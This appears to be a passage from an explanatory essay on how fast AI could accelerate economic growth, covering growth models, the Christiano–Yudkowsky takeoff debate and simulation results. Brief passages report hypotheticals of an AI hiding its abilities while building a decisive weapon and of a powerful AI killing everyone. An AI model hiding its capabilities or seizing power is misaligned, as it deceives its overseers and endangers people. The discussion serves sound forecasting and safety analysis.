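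The projections have also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected a gain of 19% by 2060 instead of 13%. The May slides for Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) put growth in the faster case at 4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates the 13% growth rate to 2040.

In an essay with the same title, Jones says it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over most of the difficult tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), one calculation in the essay assumes that cognitive labour is half of the economy's inputs and finds that output rises by only 19% if AI replaces all of it. That result fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5,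 the same formula would give 100%.

### Did earlier tests detect a singularity?

In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed several tests that economic data should pass if rapid progress in computing were about to cause a singularity. For example, productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of income should rise, and spending should shift towards information technology. The data failed most of the tests, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

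He published a revised version in 2021, but nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests since. Jones and Tonetti's data allow a partial update. Capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as it should before a singularity. But the share of income that goes to computers is falling, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found an additive pattern in productivity. Both are evidence against acceleration.

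The tests would give little warning of an abrupt change. In the example where AI takes over most remaining tasks in a single year, the data would look ordinary until that year.

### Will the remaining tasks need people?

People who expect explosive growth can accept most of Jones and Tonetti's model while rejecting its pace of automation. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, argues that the low elasticity matters only while human labour is the bottleneck. If robots can do any physical job about as well as a typical person by around 2030, they will remove that bottleneck. On this view, the century of data shows how quickly people built specialised machines, so it is a poor guide to how quickly AI that can learn new tasks will automate work.

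Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will still do some tasks, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth, and thinks energy will be the next limit.

The disagreement is therefore largely about robots. Bayesian Investor cites the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but this trend comes mainly from software work. Extending it to nursing and wiring requires a separate argument. Bayesian Investor thinks the software can already learn much of what it needs and that ordinary engineering will solve most of the hardware problems. Even if that is right, so few robots are made today that robots able to do every job would still need years to replace most workers.

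Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a model in which rapid growth requires less automation. Growth can exceed 20% when AI does 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% when AI does roughly 50% to 70%. Growth also depends on how quickly tasks are automated. In the example with free machines, automating 30% of tasks doubles output, so growth is 19% a year if it takes four years but only 3.6% a year if it takes twenty.

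### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively and that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth, but they consider such growth extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest a baseline of 4% to 5% a year for rich countries, though they do not call it a forecast. Moll has bet against growth of 15% in the United States by 2033.

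They ask how much richer we expect to be in fifteen years. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. This comparison makes high growth rates seem less plausible but doesn't rule them out, since a person in 1700 who reasoned the same way would have dismissed modern growth.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

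1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to human services or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

Forecasts differ most on the first assumption, how much of the economy's work AI will do. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs economists have used. Daron Acemoglu assumed in 2024 that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of output and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI would do about 5% of the economy's work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. They also assumed larger savings on each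 task and estimated a productivity gain of 6.8% over the decade, about ten times Acemoglu's. Even in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's 2026 model, AI does about 30% of the work by 2030.

History also suggests that adoption will be slow. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors brought their full benefit. People who expect explosive growth reply that AI can help with its own adoption, and that an AI worker could fit into an existing job as a new employee does. This could shorten the delay considerably in office work. It helps less where firms need new machinery or legal permission, or must decide who is responsible for mistakes.

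The second assumption raises Baumol's argument again. If AI and robots can provide everything people want, production can keep growing along with spending. But if people strongly prefer human carers, teachers or musicians, total output can grow slowly even while factories double their production every year. Bayesian Investor replies that industrial expansion doesn't need such work. That may be correct, but how much the expansion adds to GDP depends on what people will pay for its products. If care takes up most of their spending, doubling factory output adds little to GDP.

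Firms' current behaviour gives some support to the third assumption. According to a study summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026), AI companies' investment plans make sense only if they expect productivity in their sector to rise by about 170%. In the moderate scenario, that investment raises GDP by 5 percentage points by 2030, or a little over one point a year. The highest estimate, 58 points, would bring double-digit growth, but it depends on speculative further booms. These plans show that firms will invest in advance, but not that anyone will buy the output. Most growth models rule out weak demand by assuming that firms invest everything people save. If workers lost their wages and the owners of AI neither spent nor invested the difference, actual growth would be lower than these models predict.

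Cyber incidents would have to be large and frequent to prevent double-digit growth. If output were doubling every four years and an attack permanently destroyed a tenth of it, the economy would make up the loss in about seven months. Repeated attacks, or expensive precautions against them, would lower the growth rate for as long as they continued. Jones points out that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one essential part of a system, while growth requires improving almost all of them.

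The fifth assumption may not be necessary. The cheap AI workers that Erdil and Besiroglu describe and the automated industry that Binder describes would each raise growth well above 10% without better technology. Explosive research would make cheap, capable AI more likely, but there are other ways to get it.

If research is necessary, it may also have bottlenecks. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power limits how many experiments AI systems that do research can run, so they will have a limited effect until they are better than the best people at predicting which experiments will work. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks.

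The case for 4% to 5% growth is therefore strongest where it relies on slow adoption and on what people want to buy. It covers the next fifteen years, and Moll and Imas leave open how fast the economy might grow by 2080.

### What lowers growth and what only delays it?

An obstacle can reduce the highest growth rate the economy ever reaches, or it can make the same rate arrive later.

Construction time lowers the peak. The self-reproducing industry in the earlier example adds 80% to its equipment each year and loses 10% to wear. If new equipment starts working only after a delay of T years, the continuous growth rate g satisfies

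g = 0.8 × e^(−gT) − 0.1

| Construction time | Industry doubles in |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years |
| Six months | 1.3 years |
| Two years | 2.2 years |
| Five years | 3.5 years |

If new factories, mines and power stations took an average of two years to build, this industry could never double in one year. Binder's half-year delay is short for a power station or a chip factory. Better robots could shorten construction, so this limit on growth may rise over time.

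Energy can also cap growth, because output can grow only as fast as the energy supply and output per unit of energy combined. If the energy supply grows by 10% a year and output per unit of energy by 5%, output can grow by at most 15.5% a year, which doubles it in just under five years. For output to grow by 100% a year, the world would have to build power stations much faster or produce things that need far less energy. Binder's estimates suggest that energy output could eventually double in about a year, so energy would probably slow the early stages more than it would lower the peak growth rate.

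Land and raw materials limit the level of output rather than its growth rate. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times as much. Even if Morris is right, the world could complete an eight-year, a four-year, a two-year and a one-year doubling before it needed different resources, because together they multiply output by only 16.

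Tasks that always need people also limit the level of output. If people had to do 5% of today's human tasks forever, output could still rise 400-fold with σ at 0.5, and 72-fold with σ at 0.3. Both allow at least six doublings, some of which could be very fast if machines took over the other tasks quickly. Growth would then fall to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

Regulation can have any of these effects. A temporary ban on AI workers mainly delays growth, while slow permitting for power stations lowers the growth rate while the delays last. Rules that require a human doctor or judge limit the level of output by keeping some tasks unautomated. They would prevent output from doubling in a year only if they covered a large part of what people buy.

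## Would weaker AI transform the economy before stronger AI arrives?

Regulation and slow adoption could keep growth near its present rate for years while AI keeps improving. If a much stronger system then arrived and got around those obstacles, the economy could skip the intermediate stages. Christiano thinks weaker systems will have transformed the economy before a much stronger one arrives. Yudkowsky thinks they will hardly affect growth before the strongest one kills everyone. They disagree about both how AI improves and how quickly the world adopts useful systems.

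### Why a slightly worse system might come first

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it earlier. He also argued that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. So before AI can make the economy grow by 100% a year, somewhat weaker AI should make it grow by perhaps 50% a year. He expected the gap between the two to last years, not months or decades.

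Developers have a financial reason to build weaker AI rather than wait until they can build stronger AI. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world. That earlier system would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

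He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* takes a similar view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It measures a jump in technology by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are very rare. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AGI is more likely than other technologies to bring one, though it considers the question open.

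### Could one small improvement change everything?

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If the last system before transformative AI resembles a chimpanzee, it will have little economic use. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* estimates that the step from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and that the same fraction of the history of AI research is about one year. That is too short for the economy to double over four years, though the post calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

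Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could bring a huge gain in abilities that evolution had neglected. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful. If a simple change could make a product ten times better, they would probably have made that change already.

Yudkowsky responded to the essay point by point in a written debate in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that AI developers aim at usefulness and evolution did not. But changes to relatively few genes turned an ape into a species that can do nuclear physics. He thought this showed that some small design changes bring abilities in many fields at once. AI developers could find such a change before their earlier products had time to spread through the economy.

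This is a good reason to think such a jump is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is. We have only one example, from a process that was not aimed at producing the abilities in question.

Christiano's essay also considers whether AI lacks one key insight. He thought important technologies had rarely depended on a single insight, and that AI had depended on them even less. Yudkowsky offered several counterexamples. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the successful one. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, broke the trend in computer Go with only modest technical novelty.

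Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump over earlier Go programs to a change in funding. Individual programmers had built the best earlier programs, and then a large laboratory took over. He thought such a jump would be harder once an industry had invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky doubted that the money would fund the right research. He argued that companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small team found the crucial method in a neglected area.

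Another objection is that AI might be of limited use until it becomes general enough to learn anything, and then improve very quickly. Christiano expected developers to reach this threshold early because generality is so valuable. They would accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but didn't think it answered the objection. He argued that developers could give the first weak general system a hundred times more computing power, and it might become dangerous long before earlier systems had doubled the economy.

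The last major objection concerns self-improvement. Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at improving AI. At some point, people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of the pace might take six months, and the one after that three months. He also argued that AI will be about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, so the change should begin at a familiar speed. He expected AI at that point to take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

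Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, 5,000 generations leave about 7 in the first case and 148,000 in the second. But at 1.001 the reaction grows by only 0.1% per generation, so whether it is sudden depends on how long a generation lasts. Likewise, in Ord's models, whether self-improvement is sudden depends on how long each generation of AI lasts.

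### Ordinary growth until the end

Economic growth might not rise smoothly even if AI improved smoothly. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep most of the benefits of weaker AI out of the economy. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day but getting permission to sell it took far longer, so AI that designed it in an hour would change little. Builders could make better houses, but many places forbid building them. Flawless translation software would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car.

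A sufficiently powerful AI would need no permits. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, it kills everyone while growth is still near 5% a year.

On this path, output grows 5% in the year before the catastrophe. Growth figures up to that point would look just like those of a world where AI never mattered much. After the catastrophe, nobody is left to trade or measure output, so the one-year doubling in Christiano's test never occurs.

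AI systems might also hide what they can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. It would have to hide its abilities for only a year, during which it would add less to output than it could.

On regulation, Christiano replied that AI could improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips. Some governments might block all of these improvements, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. Yudkowsky pointed out that no developed country has open borders, although he thought opening them would greatly increase world output. He took this as evidence that governments everywhere can make the same costly mistake.

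Rapid growth might not require many firms to adopt AI, either. Christiano said Google already accounted for about 1% of the American economy. In his scenario, Google and its competitors would grow to 10% or 20%, and they could spend much of their income on chips, data centres and more AI research.

He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. This resembles lifting a ban on AI workers after their cost has fallen.

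Near the end of the debate, Christiano proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. They did not settle the terms that night, and one difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

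### The threefold rule

If AI output adds to human output, as in Christiano's reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, the line between a slow and a fast takeoff is where AI output roughly triples each year. We can find the exact limit by holding human output at 1 and multiplying AI output by k every year.

Let r be AI output when the first one-year doubling begins. Total output is then 1 + r, and a year later it is 1 + kr. Since output doubles in that year,

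1 + kr = 2(1 + r)

which gives r = 1/(k − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of k⁴. The path passes the test if total output at least doubled over those four years:

1 + r ≥ 2(1 + r/k⁴)

Substituting the value of r and rearranging leaves

k + 2/k⁴ ≤ 3

This holds up to k = 2.97. The second term is very small, so the limit is almost exactly 3.

If human output grows by 3% a year, it accounts for part of the four-year doubling, and the limit rises to about 3.2. The table includes this growth.

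| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output as a share of human output when the doubling year begins | Total output after the four earlier years (start = 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.13 | passes |
| 3 | 97% | 2.19 | passes |
| 3.2 | 81% | 2.02 | passes narrowly |
| 4 | 49% | 1.67 | fails |
| 10 | 12% | 1.26 | fails |

A sector that grows 3.2-fold a year doubles in about seven months, which matches the limit in Hanson's model for a new sector that adds to the old economy. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because the human part always grows more slowly.

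The rule depends on how fast AI output grows when it is a large part of the economy. Growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to that. When he wrote the comment, Christiano thought AI output was growing by more than threefold a year. On this model, that rate would mean a fast takeoff if it continued, but he expected several things to slow the growth.

### When people and AI need each other

Most importantly, the additive model leaves out complementarity. In the model, a person with an AI assistant produces only what the two would produce separately, but in practice people and AI often achieve more together. For example, AI may write a program in minutes, while a person decides what the program should do and checks the result.

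The CES formula used for Hanson's growth modes can describe this. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, it becomes

total output = (√human output + √AI output)²

If AI output is 1% of human output, total output is 21% higher than without AI, compared with 1% higher in the additive model. AI therefore affects growth much earlier. As AI improves further, total output rises less abruptly because the formula uses the square root of AI output.

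To find the new limit, we again hold human output at 1 and let q be the square root of AI output when the doubling year begins. Four years earlier, AI contributed little, so total output was close to 1. Output has doubled since then if (1 + q)² is 2, which makes q equal to √2 − 1, or 0.41. For output to double again in the next year, 1 + q√k must equal 2, so √k is 1/q, or 2.41, and k is about 5.8. Counting AI's small contribution four years earlier lowers this to 5.6, and human growth of 3% raises it to 6.6.

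| Elasticity of substitution between people and AI | Fastest yearly growth of AI output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 3.2-fold |
| 4 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 6.6-fold |

Even moderate complementarity doubles the permitted growth factor. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, human work would eventually limit growth, as in the bottleneck models.

Christiano thought AI might handle short tasks well before it could manage long projects, so people would supply the long-term planning. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this form of complementarity alone would produce a clearly slow takeoff. However, he also saw plausible arguments that complementarity would be low. A company may gain a great deal by removing people from a process entirely, for instance because AI no longer has to wait for them.

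Other factors that slow AI include the time it takes to build computers and the limited gains from adding researchers to the same problem. Investment also cannot keep multiplying once it is huge.

Christiano also saw two reasons that stronger AI might arrive before weaker AI transformed the economy. First, very few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems may do so. If half of AI's work went into improving AI, progress could accelerate once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of the billions in the whole economy. Second, the value of additional AI might rise steeply as the systems improved, so income from AI would grow faster than computing power.

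### How the probabilities have changed

Christiano at first put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and Astral Codex Ten later reported it as about a third. He gave only 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of future that Yudkowsky described. He had meant the four-to-one ratio to be more abrupt than anything in the historical record, but accepted that this was wrong when a reader told him about the two possible failures around the beginning of farming. He then compared the threshold to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

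In the comment with the threefold rule, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40% and 50%. The comment is undated, but in it he puts annual revenue from general AI systems in the billions of dollars, which suggests he wrote it around 2023. He put most of that probability on paths close to the limit. He thought an extreme jump had become less likely and put it below 10%, depending on the definition. His view had therefore moved further from Yudkowsky's, even though he now gave "fast takeoff", as the test defines it, a higher probability.

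Yudkowsky gave no probability in the debate. A reader who tried to summarise his view put the chance of a slow takeoff at "far less than 30%", because it requires so many things to go right. Developers would have to build AI that can transform the economy but does not lead to superintelligence within four years, and no other route to superintelligence could succeed in that time. Companies would have to want to use the technology widely, and governments would have to let them. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied to affirm the summary. Another reader then guessed that Yudkowsky gave 5% to a slow takeoff, 80% to a fast one and 15% to something else.

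These conditions are partly linked. If AI becomes profitable, companies will want to use it and governments will come under pressure to allow it. If superintelligence takes longer, weaker AI has more time to spread. Needing all of these conditions makes a slow takeoff less certain, but multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make it seem less likely than it is.

### Too little time for weaker AI

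Kokotajlo made the timing condition into a separate argument in the discussion after the 2021 debate. He reasoned that if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view implied that output would double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029, and that growth should probably have begun to accelerate already. Since it had not, either human-level AI would arrive later or the takeoff would be fast. Christiano mostly concluded that it would arrive later, whereas Kokotajlo, who had other reasons to expect it soon, mostly concluded that the takeoff would be fast.

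He returned to the argument around the end of 2024, after OpenAI had announced its o3 model. He expected superintelligence within a few years and thought output would then double in a year or less, so weaker systems would not have time to double it first. Christiano had accepted much of this reasoning, and considered very short timelines the most realistic reason to expect a fast takeoff without making predictions about existing AI.

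Some of the years in Kokotajlo's example have now passed. The IMF's figures for 2025 to 2027 add up to growth of about 10%. For output to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, it would have to grow by 81% in 2028 alone. A slow takeoff with a one-year doubling in 2029 is therefore practically impossible. If the one-year doubling began in January 2031, a slow takeoff would still require growth to average about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030.

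But superintelligence by 2030 would not guarantee a fast takeoff. Christiano's test measures output, and even a superintelligent system would need machinery, metal and electricity to increase it. Producing these takes time, which is why the economy in Binder's model passes the test even though automation is instantaneous. Kokotajlo's argument works only if superintelligence could avoid these delays, or if weaker AI had already built much of the necessary industry without raising growth. He also doubts that GDP is the right thing to measure.

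### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

Recent experience supports the first half of Christiano's argument. In 2021, he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming considerably before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Weaker AI has become useful in stages, even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers report is much too high. This is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view. He said he would not be surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, and he considered software relatively lightly regulated.

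We cannot yet use world output to test the second half, that weaker AI will have almost as large an effect on the economy. In the additive model with threefold growth, AI output is only about 1.3% of human output four years before the doubling year begins, and it adds less than 3 percentage points to growth over the next year. Growth in a slow takeoff can therefore look almost ordinary until about four years before the first one-year doubling, so present growth of about 3% is weak evidence about what will happen in the late 2030s.

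Christiano argued that AI revenue could provide evidence sooner. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think general AI's annual revenue could reach anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion before explosive growth begins, with each tenfold range equally likely. When revenue passes $1 billion, a third of these possibilities are ruled out, and the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, two-thirds are ruled out, and the total shift is a factor of 3.

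The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that his belief in a fast takeoff did not imply any such range. He thought transformative AI would need a different design from today's language models. Those models might become as important as the internet and then stop improving, so we could learn little from their revenue about how suddenly the later design would take over. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least predict that existing systems will not transform the economy first. This seems right, but it means revenue in the billions is only weak evidence against Byrnes, while revenue in the tens of trillions would be strong evidence. AI revenue has grown far beyond its 2023 level but is still much closer to billions than to tens of trillions.

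Some industries have put new AI capabilities to wide use much faster than others. AI companies use new models in their own research almost immediately, while world growth has hardly changed and manufacturers still build few robots. This fits Yudkowsky's view of adoption better than the idea that useful AI quickly raises output everywhere.

But a long delay alone does not make growth skip stages. If every new system took six years to spread, systems introduced in 2028, 2030 and 2032 would reach wide use in 2034, 2036 and 2038. Their effects would come later but just as gradually. If the delay instead fell from six years to four and then to two, all three would reach wide use in 2034. Christiano expected deployment to speed up gradually, with AI of intermediate strength taking an intermediate time to spread. Even a gradual speedup can make the effects arrive together, as in this example.

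## What growth paths do simulation models produce?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples. A simulation model instead needs a number for every step between spending on AI and economic output, from which it calculates growth year by year. Four models bear on Christiano's test: Tom Davidson's (2023), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's (2024), Epoch AI's GATE (2025), and Anthropic's model of the American economy (September 2026). In most of the paths that go far enough to judge, growth passes through intermediate stages. But all four models assume that AI takes over work smoothly, which weakens their support for a slow takeoff.

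### From computing power to automated tasks

Davidson's model in the *Takeoff speeds report* begins with computing power. As companies buy more chips, and as chips and algorithms improve, developers can train AI that does a larger share of cognitive tasks. Automation then raises output and speeds up research, which leads to more computing power.

Davidson weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. He counted AI as able to perform a task if firms could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computers. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI has to be able to write more than that each day.

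His main measure of speed is the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

The starting point of that period may now be close. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's model, uses a measure of how much of people's work involves tasks for which they use Claude significantly. It averages 22% in cognitive occupations, with tasks where Claude only assists counted at half weight. But people still do most of this work without AI, and using AI for part of a task is easier than handing over the whole task, so the figure does not show that AI has reached Davidson's 20%.

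Davidson also expected AI to be cheaper than people as soon as it could replace them. A chip that rented for $1 an hour did about 10^14 operations a second, so matching the brain's estimated 10^15 would cost about $10 an hour. AI workers that are cheap from the start make an abrupt change more likely, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's surge. Davidson acknowledged that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and high demand could raise the price of chips.

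Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), uses a simple rule to turn computing power into automation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms, automates the same number of additional tasks:

share automated = f + (1 − f) × n / D

Here f is the share of tasks automated at the start, n is the number of tenfold increases since then, and D is the number needed to automate every task. If f is 10% and D is 5, each tenfold increase automates another 18% of all tasks. A small D means that the easiest and hardest tasks need similar amounts of computing power, so AI moves quickly from doing a few tasks to doing all of them.

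GATE also lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power each time the AI does a task. In one example, using 100 times as much computing power per task has the same effect as using ten times as much in training. AI can therefore do a hard task with a lot of computing power before it can do it with little, which makes automation more gradual. This only works within limits, because extra computing power per task cannot make up for a training run that is far too small.

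In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Machines eventually do every task if complexity has a maximum, but people never run out of work if there are always enough more complex tasks.

The formula for free machines used earlier, with an elasticity of 0.5, shows how much this matters. Suppose computing power grows tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase automates 10% of the tasks that people still do, output grows by a steady 23% a year, so it doubles about every three years and never within one year. If each increase instead automates 10% of the original tasks, growth starts at the same 23% but keeps rising, and the first one-year doubling begins after about six and a half years. The two economies would look almost the same in the first year, and both would reach the four-year stage.

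### From automated tasks to output

Davidson distinguished the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its effects on the world. The capability takeoff could be fast and the economic one slow if regulations and other obstacles kept advanced AI out of the economy and then were lifted over decades. The economic takeoff could instead be faster if firms adopted stronger AI more quickly than weaker AI. He considered the effects more important but harder to predict, and his figures for them leave out several possible delays.

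Physical capital limits AI's effect on output in his model. With buildings, machines and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. AI can design a house in seconds, but building it still takes materials and equipment. If output rose fourfold at a steady rate over three years, it would grow by 59% a year, which is very fast but short of doubling in a year. Growth could continue afterwards only if AI also improved technology or added to capital.

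GATE models investment as the choice of an imaginary planner, who divides world output among consumption, chips, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the division that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Computing power can train better AI, which does more kinds of work, or run more copies of existing AI as digital workers. These workers raise output, and part of the increase pays for more computing power.

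The economy cannot expand its capital as fast as the planner might like, because rapid expansion costs more:

cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

I is the capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and a measures how hard it is to expand the stock quickly. If a is two years, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs twice the normal price. Computing power has a similar penalty, which represents shortages in the chip supply chain.

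GATE has no general technological progress outside AI. *GATE* explains that if AI could also improve technology in the rest of the economy, growth would often become hyperbolic, and a planner cannot sensibly weigh infinite future consumption. Without that feedback, growth tends to level off after full automation. But GATE also makes automation easier than it would really be. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says the model assumes that AI software can replace human labour at every task, although many tasks would also need robots or other equipment.

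Users of Anthropic's model choose how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how widely people use AI and how much more productive it makes them. The model then calculates the results up to 2030. It doesn't predict AI progress from computing power. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

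Multiplying the inputs gives the approximate effect on productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of work that AI can affect, d is the share of that work people do with AI, and a is the logarithmic gain in productivity on the work done with AI. In the extreme scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Total output rises by more than that because firms add capital to do the work that AI has automated.

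### How fast do the modelled economies grow?

Davidson restated Christiano's test as a comparison between successive doublings. Christiano had expected each doubling to take about half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones a little more than half. Starting from today's doubling time of 23 years, this could give doublings of about 6.6, 1.9 and 1.0 years. Growth would average 11% a year during the first and 45% during the second, so this path would easily pass the test.

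He also thought there was more than a 20% chance that some doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before. This could still be a slow takeoff. An eighth of today's 23-year doubling time is 2.9 years, so a sudden jump from there could bring the economy to an intermediate stage instead of past it. A jump from an eight-year doubling to a one-year doubling would not be a slow takeoff.

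Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* gives headline growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% or so during automation, or about 6% to 60% a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. Even at 60%, output takes about a year and a half to double, so these paths could reach the four-year and two-year doubling stages but not the one-year stage. This is the third outcome that Barnett pointed out.

The exact figures deserve little weight. With its default settings, GATE gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely. The model immediately assigns a fifth of world output to AI, far more than anyone is investing. Three optional additions reduce such early growth:

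- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors are unsure how much work AI will eventually be able to do.
- Workers who lose their jobs to AI do not move smoothly into other work.

In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends using the model for general patterns rather than precise predictions. It also warns that some settings cause calculation errors, so a surprising result may not follow from the economics. If a slight change in the settings changes the result a great deal, the result may come from such an error.

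Anthropic's three scenarios cover a wide range. The figures below are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
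| American output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.5% | 16.6% |

The highest growth rate Korinek and colleagues report is 15.4%, a logarithmic rate equal to 16.6% in ordinary terms, which doubles output in 4.5 years. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

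Growth accelerates sharply in the extreme scenario because capabilities and adoption rise together. Between mid-2026 and 2030, the share of work that AI can affect rises from 14% to 50%, and the share of that work people do with AI rises from 10% to 60%. As a result, the share of all work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30%. Output is about 16% above the path without AI at the start of 2029 and 32% above it a year later, so about half of the gain comes in the last year.

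Even so, American output rises by only about 43% in the four years before 2030. If growth then averaged about 20% a year for three years, output would double in the four years from the start of 2029. The model stops too early to show whether that happens, or whether output then doubles in a single year.

World output would also grow more slowly than American output if other countries adopted AI later. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of world output and grows by 16.6% while the rest of the world grows by 3%. World growth would then be 6.4%, which is too slow for output to double in eight years.

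The model also leaves out the developments most likely to determine whether growth accelerates in stages. It assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it ends in 2030. AI in the model can therefore affect at most the 62% of work that is in cognitive occupations, so its spread to more work would eventually stop adding to growth.

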